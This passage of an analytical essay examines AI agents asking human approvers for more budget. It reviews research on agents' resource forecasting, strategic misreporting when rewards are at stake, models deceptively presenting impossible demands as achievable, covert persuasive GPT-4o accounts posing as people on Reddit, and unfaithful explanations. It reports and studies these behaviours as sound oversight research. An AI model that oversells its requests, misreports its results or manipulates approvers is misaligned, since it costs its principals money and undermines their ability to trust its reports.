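Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies should put spending control in a separate system outside the agent. This doesn't make the results wrong. Ramp says the findings held up with other prompts, scoring rules and coding models, but it doesn't give the figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

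### Does it help to tell an agent its budget?

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown of tokens, now built into its service, that most of its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, receive as they work. According to the documentation, the model uses the countdown to pace itself and to finish with a summary of its progress before the tokens run out. The countdown is only a hint, and only the developer can extend it. Of Ramp's four Claude controllers, only Opus 4.7 supports the feature. Ramp's agents ignored a counter in their prompts, but a model designed to use a countdown may behave differently. The documentation gives no test results that would show whether it does.

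The most careful test of telling agents their budget is *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026), which used small open models. Its main experiment had a 30-billion-parameter coding model repair 136 short Python functions, four times in each condition. In three of the conditions below, a cap stopped the run after roughly two attempts' worth of tokens. Some of the capped agents got a sentence stating the budget. Others got a placebo, an irrelevant sentence of similar length that said the task was one of a batch of evaluations.

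| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, budget announced | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap lowered success by 20 points and cut the tokens used per solved task to about a twelfth. Compared with saying nothing, success was 4.4 points higher when the prompt announced the cap and 7.2 points higher when it included the irrelevant sentence instead. The announcement therefore did 2.8 points worse than the irrelevant sentence (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7), and 4.2 points worse under a tighter cap. A countdown on every turn did no better than an irrelevant line on every turn.

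It isn't clear why a placebo sentence about nothing in particular helped so much. Nabi and colleagues suspect that almost any added sentence changes a model's behaviour, though they tried only one placebo. Their models and tasks were also much smaller than those in commercial use, and they leave open whether the strongest models would respond differently. Still, the placebo's effect matters for any experiment that changes an agent's instructions and attributes the result to the content of the new instructions.

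Agents often do need more resources. On a second set of tasks in the same study, success rose from 63.0% with a cap of one attempt to 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports a similar result at a larger scale. A cap of 5 million tokens ended 21 of its 60 runs, and some of those agents produced substantially better work when the researchers let them continue. The other 39 runs ended when the agent declared itself finished, sometimes with a poor result. An approver who refuses every extension would therefore lose some good work, and can't rely on agents to say when they have stopped too early.

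### Spending too little and too much

An agent might ignore a stated budget and still spend sensibly. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests this by pricing every action. Searching local documents costs 18 units, reading one costs 22, and using a "deep research" tool costs 260. The agent needs deep research to find the answer in 115 of the 304 tasks, while a cheap search is enough in another 72.

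GPT-5.4 hardly ever used the deep research it needed. The full route to an answer required about 322 units. With a budget of 202 units, which was too small for this, it used deep research in none of the 115 tasks. With 370 units it did so once, and with 644 three times. In most of these runs it called no tools.

Other models made the opposite mistake. On the 72 tasks that needed few resources, Claude Sonnet exceeded its budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time. When Wu and colleagues raised the budget for these tasks from 90 to 480 units, Gemini's use of deep research rose from 1.4% to 19.4%, although none of the tasks required it. The three models gave correct answers that stayed within budget and drew on the evidence on 3.9% to 24.0% of all tasks.

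The prices are in abstract units, and each model got one try per task at each budget, so the exact rates may not carry over to real work. But the pattern makes spending hard to interpret, because GPT-5.4 had very good reason to spend more and hardly ever did, while Gemini spent more largely because its budget allowed it. *R³-Bench* (2026) finds a related weakness in six leading models, which did worse when several problems shared one budget than their results on single problems would suggest.

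### Can agents estimate what they need?

*BAGEN* tests this more directly, using a method called rollout-replay. A model first works through a task with no budget limit while the researchers log each step and the resources it uses. They then show the same model the log up to some turn, tell it how much it has used, and ask how much more it will need. The model must give a range, or answer "impossible" if it thinks it can no longer finish within the budget. Because the run is already over, the researchers can compare each answer with what happened. They ask the question at every turn except the last, but only at a sample of turns in the longest runs.

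This separates forecasting from doing the work. It also keeps the tokens the model uses for forecasts out of the task's token count.

The study covers five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, in four settings. The settings are the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that need a search, SWE-bench software repairs, and a simulated warehouse business where the budget consists of money, time and storage space. In all twenty combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them, and weaker models were more optimistic.

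The predicted cost ranges were often wrong, even for runs that went on to succeed. On software repairs, the true cost fell inside the best model's range 44% of the time and inside the worst model's 6.5% of the time. In the warehouse, projecting past spending forward often predicted the remaining cost as well as the model did, so an approver might not need the agent's forecast.

Bai and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to predict their token use before starting a task. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. Some of the older models also used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task.

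The most worrying result for an approver is that, in runs that went on to fail, models that had used 60% of their budget still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. An agent asked to justify an extension halfway through a hopeless task would therefore probably write that it could still finish.

The warnings are still useful. *BAGEN* calculates that if a controller ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible", it would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The saving would be largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, which also raised the most false alarms, answering "impossible" at 6.6% of the points checked in runs that went on to succeed. Opus 4.7 did so at 2.2% and would save the least. An approver could therefore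 give considerable weight to "impossible" and much less to "feasible".

Training can improve some of these abilities. After training on worked examples, a small model's accuracy at judging whether it could still finish a Sokoban puzzle rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its estimated cost ranges remained poor, containing the true cost only 47% of the time even after further training with rewards. When trained with rewards alone, the model either answered "impossible" to everything or gave answers in an invalid format. Models also kept only 17 to 36% of their estimation score when they moved to a different task.

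### The habit of carrying on

Agents also continue when they have good reason to stop. Bai and colleagues looked at 100 software problems that all eight of their models failed to solve. The models generally used more tokens on these than on the problems they all solved. For Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, the difference was about 2 million tokens per problem. If the models could recognise a hopeless problem, they might have given up early and used fewer tokens.

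*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) examined agents that kept querying a source that kept failing. The agents tended to use up the budget they were told they had, answering at the eighth action when told they had 8 and at the sixteenth when told they had 16. The larger budget roughly doubled their calls to the failing source and didn't improve their success.

### Why honest optimism still costs money

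None of this shows agents exaggerating to win approval. The models in *BAGEN* gave their estimates to researchers who had nothing to grant, so the models gained nothing by being optimistic. An agent that keeps querying a dead source wastes its budget without persuading anyone, and an agent that never asks for more makes no request that it could exaggerate.

The approver still loses as much from sincere optimism as from exaggeration, as in the $10 repair. Underestimated costs do less obvious damage, because the approver ends up paying in instalments. Suppose an agent sincerely estimates that another $5 will finish the repair. The approver pays, the money runs out, and the agent again estimates that $5 more will be enough. If the repair works after the third payment, the approver has spent $15 on something worth $10. Each payment looked right given the agent's estimate, since money already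 spent is no reason to refuse the next $5.

Error and strategy call for different responses. An approver with good records can easily correct for a stable error. If the claims an agent makes with 70% confidence come true 30% of the time, the approver can read 70% as 30%. This stops working if the agent has learned to write whatever gets approved, because it may start writing 95% once the approver discounts 70%.

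### How to tell error from strategy

Strategic overselling should depend on what the agent stands to gain. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test for deception in general. Its 1,532 tasks come in pairs, with the same facts, tools and budget in both versions. One version gives routine instructions, and the other adds something that might induce the agent to misreport, such as a reward, a penalty, weak checking or a conflict between goals. An agent that misreports because it is confused should do so about equally often in both.

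Across nine models and three kinds of task, misreporting rose by about 42 percentage points on average when the models had an incentive to misreport. When reporting the results of tools, GPT 5.6-Sol misreported 2.2% of the time in the routine version and 36.8% in the version with an incentive. Rewards had the strongest effect on eight of the nine models in these tasks. The tasks weren't resource requests, but the results show that recent models can report the same facts less truthfully when they have something to gain.

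In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models impossible engineering demands, such as proving from a few tests that a system has no defects. They counted an answer as deceptive only if the model recognised that the demand was impossible but presented it as achievable. If the model didn't notice the problem, they counted the answer as a capability failure. Across seven models, 49.88% of answers were deceptive even when the instructions included no reward or pressure.

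A test for resource requests could combine these designs with *BAGEN*'s replay method. Researchers would stop a logged run with a known outcome at the point where the budget ran out. In one version, they would ask the agent for its chance of success and tell it that nothing depends on the answer. In the other, they would ask it to write a request to an approver. If the true chance is 30%, four hypothetical agents might answer like this.

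| Agent | Estimate with nothing at stake | Claim in the request | Error | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and honest | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Optimistic | 70% | 70% | 40 points | 0 |
| Strategic | 30% | 70% | 0 | 40 points |
| Some of both | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 20 points |

An approver would see the same 70% from the last three. Only comparing the two versions distinguishes them. The true chance has to be calculated from many runs with similar evidence, since a single outcome isn't enough to estimate a probability well.

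There is some evidence that models can give two such different answers. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asked models how likely their answers were to be true and, separately, how committed they were to defending them. When told to give false answers, the models rated those answers only 5 to 12% likely to be true, but rated their commitment to defending them at 21 to 52%.

If an agent claims more confidence in its request than in its private log, that alone is weak evidence of strategy, because people also write more confidently in a budget request than in a private note, and the model may be imitating them. Changing the approver's behavior would help distinguish the two. If the approver's threshold moves from 50% to 80% and the agent's claims on the same evidence move from 60% to 85%, the agent is adjusting its claims to the threshold. A strategic agent should also claim less when it learns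 that the approver will read the log. The most informative test may be to reward the agent for being refused. An agent that is merely optimistic would keep claiming 70%, while a strategic one would lower its estimate. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes a similar incentive outside resource requests, where agents can gain by overstating their confidence when it determines whose work gets used.

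The test would need a placebo, because an irrelevant sentence added 7.2 points in Nabi and colleagues' study. It would also need to use few inducements. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 four inducements instead of one, deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, mostly because the model refused to go along. An approver who only says yes or no is probably a better test than a dramatic story about what happens if the agent fails.

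To show that the agent had learned to oversell, researchers would have to run the test before and after training on approvals, and compare the result with that of an agent trained on accurate estimates. They should track the private estimates as well as the gap between private and stated ones, because training on approvals might raise both estimates together. For example, an agent that once answered 30% in private might come to answer 70% both in private and in its requests. It would then count as an honest optimist in the table, even though its optimism came from training on approvals.

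A private estimate also doesn't directly show what the model believed. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that an answer to a later, easier question doesn't establish what a model believed when it answered the earlier one. On this view, to call a statement deceptive, researchers must show that the model wrote it partly because it could mislead the reader. Varying the approver's threshold comes closer to showing this than asking the agent what it really thinks. Most approvers would only need to know that the agent makes higher claims whenever approval requires them.

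## How persuasive are language models to the people who must decide?

An agent's exaggeration costs the approver money only if the approver believes it. Researchers have measured how well language models persuade people with political arguments, charity appeals and quiz answers, but not with budget requests. In the strongest recent study, the models were more persuasive than expert human persuaders.

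### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with stronger human persuaders than most earlier studies had used. They ran four preregistered experiments (they filed their plans before collecting data), with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

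The human persuaders included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament that 1,154 people had entered. Another 56 were debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 19 were professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

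| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement over control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment, where the AI did slightly better than it did overall. The researchers also estimated each human's effect separately in the first two experiments, and no individual beat the AI's average.

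People can say they agree with a policy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

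Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that people may not treat a few pence the way they treat a real donation. The objection is fair, but the participants were giving up their own money, whereas most approvers spend their employer's.

The effects on opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The donation effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The fading is important for elections but hardly matters for a budget request, which an approver may decide on within minutes of reading it.

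### Where the advantage came from

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second.

To close the gap with the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then wrote longer messages with 54% more checkable claims, but became only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

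Slowing the AI down worked much better. When it had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about 55 words, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

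The models' advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of material they can produce in a short conversation, and much less from skill with words. The experiment capped speed and length together, so it can't show which matters more. It also made things harder for the humans than ordinary office work would, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while the other person was writing. An employee with an afternoon to draft a budget request would probably lose to a model by less.

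The slowed AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. An approver who limits justifications to a short paragraph might remove the model's advantage over a champion debater, but the model would still be about as persuasive as one.

### What makes a model more persuasive

An earlier, larger study also pointed to information as the main cause. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They randomly varied the model, its training and the persuasion strategy in its instructions, and used another model to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

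Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model personal information about the reader added less than half a point.

The researchers also tried to train models to be persuasive, in two ways that resemble how an agent might learn to write requests. First, they trained models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which produced no detectable gain (0.26 points). Second, they trained a scoring model to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. The persuader drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This method added 2.3 points for open models. It raised a small model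 with eight billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with a standard version of GPT-4o. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points.

The copying result fits poorly with the idea that overselling spreads by imitation. But Dalmiere and colleagues found roughly the opposite, with a clear gain from copying and none from using readers' reactions. It seems hard to predict which method will work for a given model and task.

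Choosing the best of twelve drafts is also easy, because it doesn't require changing the model that writes them. A company with a few thousand past requests could train a program on them to predict approval, then have its agents submit whichever draft scored highest. The company might describe this as improving the quality of its requests.

The most effective of the eight strategies was instructing the model to provide facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion, such as reframing an issue in terms of the reader's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

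### More claims, fewer of them true

Most of the models' claims were accurate (81% passed the check), but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

The instruction to provide facts had the largest effect on one version of GPT-4o, whose claims were accurate 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% of the time under the others. The model also made over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten. At those rates, a reader would see at least nine inaccurate claims in a conversation with the instruction and about two in one without it. Selecting replies with the scoring model lowered open models' accuracy by another 2.2 points. Copying persuasive conversations made models about 5 points more accurate but didn't make them more persuasive.

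The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large model to make things up, its accuracy fell a little and its persuasiveness didn't improve. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones helped. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model told to give a lot of evidence runs short of good evidence and starts using weaker material.

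This is mildly encouraging, because an agent with plenty of true claims gains nothing by inventing false ones. However, readers apparently can't tell when an agent has run out of true claims and started inventing them. In the study with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

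An approver who asks for a fuller justification could therefore get a more convincing but less accurate one. The loss of accuracy may be smaller for resource requests, because an agent can take its facts from its own log, while the models in these studies argued about hundreds of political issues. But each detail the agent adds, such as a file it has read or a test that passes, could make a 30% chance of success look higher, even if the detail is true.

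### From opinions to actions

An approver has to act on an opinion but doesn't have to hold it for long. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to another website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

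Across conditions, the effect on people's opinions showed no detectable correlation with the effect on whether they signed a petition. Instructing the model to provide facts was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the worst of eight strategies at getting people to sign (16.2 points). The best was a combined strategy that let the model mix facts with other techniques, such as appealing to emotion or starting with a small commitment (23.7 points). The effect on signing also came mainly from people who already sympathized with the cause, while the effect on opinions came mainly from people who didn't.

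Approving a request for $5 is probably closer to signing a petition than to changing one's mind about immigration. The approver usually wants the repair finished already, so the agent only has to persuade them to act. If so, the number of facts in a justification may matter less than the debater study suggests, and a line like "approve this now and the release can still go out today" may matter more. The comparison is imperfect, though, because signing a petition is free, so signers have little reason to hesitate.

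### When there is a right answer

Unlike a political opinion, a claim that a repair works is either right or wrong. The closest experiment to this case is in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). American participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone, and others chatted about each question with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers told the persuader whether to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans won bonuses of £10, twice the basic fee.

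The model got people to choose its answer more often than human persuaders did, whether it was arguing for the right answer or the wrong one. It raised quiz takers' scores and earnings when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones. They were misled even though they had money at stake and had read a warning that their partner's input might not be helpful.

At least three questions in every quiz were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. An approver judging whether the repair will work is also forecasting, since nobody can look up the answer in advance. For the other questions, the rules banned web searches, so the quiz is a reasonable model of an approver only if the approver doesn't open the log.

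It is less clear whether a confident tone explains the model's success. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a later version of the quiz study traced part of the model's advantage to emphatic wording. In their own study, the AIs used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders but also fewer hedges, and these differences didn't account for the AIs' lead. Distrusting words like "definitely" might therefore not protect an approver much.

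### The average that found no difference

Older evidence, by contrast, shows almost no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined twelve direct comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.09). The results varied widely, and about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the comparisons rather than chance.

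The meta-analysis is a fair summary of research on earlier models. Its search ended in May 2025. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So it doesn't contradict the later finding that AI beat elite debaters in live conversation.

It may still be the better guide to resource requests in one respect, because seven of the comparisons used a single written message. In an analysis that considered several factors together, models' performance relative to humans was about half a standard deviation worse with single messages than in conversation. That figure is unreliable because the analysis estimated five separate effects from only twelve results. The analysis also implied that GPT-3 persuades better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. When Hölbling and colleagues looked at format alone, they found no detectable difference.

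A model that only matches humans at persuasion can still affect decisions. People have long talked managers into bad spending, and an agent only as good at this as an average employee could cost a lot of money if it filed many more requests.

### Why hasn't AI persuasion shown up elsewhere?

A model that can out-argue world champions may still be unable to swing an election. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a settled view is harder still. An estimate Simon cites seems to support this. It puts the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The saving is modest, even though AI writes almost for free, because a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

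Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a real audience. Tadepalli calls the conditions in the studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to sit through a long conversation.

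Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because an ad made with AI doesn't test how persuasive AI is in conversation, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The text-message campaign is the most relevant case, since it used the same medium as the studies. But its 1.7% reply rate only measures how hard it is to start a conversation. Between 10% and 20% of the voters who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, far longer than the 14 minutes in the debater study.

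In at least one case, a language model has also been very persuasive outside the laboratory. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. The same model had ranked at about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had contractors rate arguments it wrote for such posts. The Reddit accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks this makes the test more realistic, because harmful persuasion will usually be dishonest. Even so, Linch gives more weight to AI's lack of visible influence in the world, and places current AI's persuasiveness somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional.

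Others expect getting people's attention to become less of an obstacle. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could reach a person directly, through their allies and through their social media, so the person might be unable to avoid it. This forecast concerns much stronger systems, and no experiment has tested it.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that persuasive skill doesn't guarantee reach, and neither Simon nor Tadepalli disputes the studies' results. They mainly dispute whether anybody will listen. An approver has to read the request as part of the job, and few people have a settled view on whether one more attempt at a repair is worth $5. The two obstacles Simon describes are therefore mostly missing in an office, which makes the studies a better guide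 to resource requests than to elections.

### One message or a conversation

The studies differ from an office in other ways that weaken the inference. A resource request is usually one written message, but the studies that found the largest effects used conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two by having some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, so the message alone had about two-thirds to 70% of the effect.

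An approver might also spend 30 seconds on a request instead of 14 minutes, which is too little time for a model to present 37 claims. An approver with doubts, though, may ask the agent to explain or revise, as Paperclip's approval process allows. Asking is sensible, but it starts a conversation, where models have their largest advantage.

### A budget holder or a member of the public

The participants in these studies didn't have to justify their decisions to anyone. A budget holder may have to explain an overspend, probably knows the work, and can compare a request with earlier ones, all of which should make them harder to persuade. Results from the debater study weakly suggest that knowledge has this effect. The AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is small, and because it concerns only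 the gap between AI and humans, it doesn't show how far informed people moved in total.

A £10 bonus didn't protect the quiz takers from persuasion, although it is a weak substitute for the reputation a manager has at stake. Knowing that an AI wrote the request may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. None of these experiments used professional approvers, so we can only guess how well they would resist persuasion.

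Accountability can also push managers to approve requests. People will notice if the team misses a deadline because a manager refused $5, but they may never notice a wasted $5.

### Opinions or checkable claims

The most important difference is that approvers can check an agent's claims, though its effect depends almost entirely on whether they do. For example, the log shows whether "the tests now pass" is true. A request can't move approvers far from the evidence if they read the log, so the political studies have little bearing on them. Approvers who don't read it are in the same position as the quiz takers, who had no way to find the right answers to their questions.

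Even an approver who checks every factual statement in a request must still decide whether to believe the agent's forecast. If the agent says that it has tried four fixes and that a fifth has a 70% chance of working, the approver can use the log to confirm only the four attempts.

### One request or many

Participants in the studies usually discussed each issue once, whereas an approver may see hundreds of similar requests. The approver can learn from how those requests turn out, provided that people do stop trusting an adviser who is repeatedly wrong. The agent's developer can also learn which justifications work by recording which drafts were approved.

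Numbers also matter because a persuasive request changes the decision only when the case is close. Suppose an approver gets 1,000 requests like the $10 repair. Each costs $5, and their honest chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. An approver who knew those chances would grant the 500 requests with chances above 50% and gain $1,250 on average. Now suppose the agent's writing raises the approver's estimate of every chance by the same amount.

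| Rise in the approver's estimate | Requests wrongly approved | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $1,250 |
| 10 points | 100 | $1,200 |
| 20 points | 200 | $1,050 |
| 40 points | 400 | $450 |
| 50 points | 500 | $0 |

A rise of 10 points costs only $50, because the extra approvals go to repairs that were nearly worth paying for. A rise of 40 points, enough to make 30% look like 70%, costs sixteen times as much. Most effects in the studies were around 10 points. The studies measured agreement with a policy, which doesn't translate directly into probability, but if persuasion shifts approvers' estimates by about as much, it alone would do limited damage to a budget like this one.

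The approver loses more if requests cluster just below the threshold. That could easily happen, because agents with strong cases may not run out of money and agents with hopeless cases may give up. If all 1,000 repairs had a 45% chance of working, the same 10-point rise would get them all approved, and the approver would lose $500 instead of $50.

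## Do fluent explanations help a reviewer spot a weak request?

A more persuasive justification does harm only if it wins approval for requests that should be refused. A fluent explanation may or may not help the approver spot those requests. Explanations often make people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong, but in some experiments they also help people catch its mistakes.

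### Plausible and faithful explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models' explanations of their own decisions are highly plausible, meaning they sound convincing to the reader, but questionably faithful, meaning they may not reflect what produced the answer.

Suppose an agent asks for another $5 and writes that the last failing test points to a date-format bug, which should be quick to fix. The explanation is plausible because it is specific and technical, but it is faithful only if the bug is why the agent asked. If the agent would have asked whatever the tests showed, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the bug is real.

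An agent that misreads its log may still explain its mistaken reasoning faithfully, which helps a knowledgeable approver see the mistake. If the agent instead writes a better-sounding reason for the same bad decision, the approver is much less likely to notice.

Researchers often test faithfulness by putting a hint about the answer in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but its written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning is unfaithful. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), one study found that reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases, but in another study it cites, faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open models. The problem also appears without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that answers yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?".

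An agent's explanation for a budget request could also omit part of what led to the request. Ramp's agent extended its own run more often when the instructions made approval the default, so an explanation that covered only the state of the work would have left out the effect of that default.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent probably needs to reason about a bug to fix it, but it needs the justification only to get approval. So the reasoning logged during the task may be a better guide to the agent's reasons than the request is. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that step-by-step reasoning can look persuasive without reflecting how the model decided.

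### A study of false trust

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how explanations affect readers who can't check the answer. They showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

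There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning, the text it produced before answering, and the third saw a summary of that reasoning. The fourth read a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right. The fifth read a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of a reader's accepted answers that are wrong. If a reader accepts ten answers and four are wrong, false trust is 40%.

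| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. False trust was highest when readers saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to the readers' limited knowledge. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about four points, which is about four judgments, since each group judged roughly 100 wrong answers.

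The evidence of helping is strongest for the two-sided explanation, because its readers accepted more of the right answers and clearly fewer of the wrong ones. They still accepted almost half of the wrong answers, and they judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, the same as readers of the full reasoning.

Suppose 100 agents each ask for $5 to finish a $10 repair, and an approver accepts good requests as often as these readers accepted right answers and bad requests as often as they accepted wrong ones.

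| Approver sees | If 50 of the 100 repairs would work | If 30 would work |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | Gains $16 | Loses $99 |
| One-sided explanation | Gains $40 | Loses $92 |
| Two-sided explanation | Gains $52 | Loses $63 |

A perfect approver would gain $250 in the first case and $150 in the second. In both cases, the approver does better with the one-sided explanation than with the bare request. But when most of the repairs would fail, refusing them all would be better than reading any of these explanations. The two-sided explanation helps most, but the model that wrote it had nothing to gain from the answer. An agent seeking approval could include only weak arguments against its request.

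The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided explanation helpful most often, 83% of the time, although a different model had written it afterwards without knowing how R1 had worked. They rated R1's actual reasoning helpful only 56.5% of the time. When they found that reasoning helpful, they accepted more of the answers (86.7% vs. 35.6%) but judged fewer correctly (55.8% vs. 66.7%) than when they didn't. An approver should probably not take much comfort from feeling that a justification makes sense.

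### More acceptance without better decisions

A larger experiment supports the more pessimistic reading. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

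People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but their accuracy didn't improve. Acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated language, didn't increase acceptance any further, but they made people slower to decide. So an agent may gain little from exaggerating, and an approver who looks out only for exaggerated language will miss the neutral explanations, which had the clearest effect.

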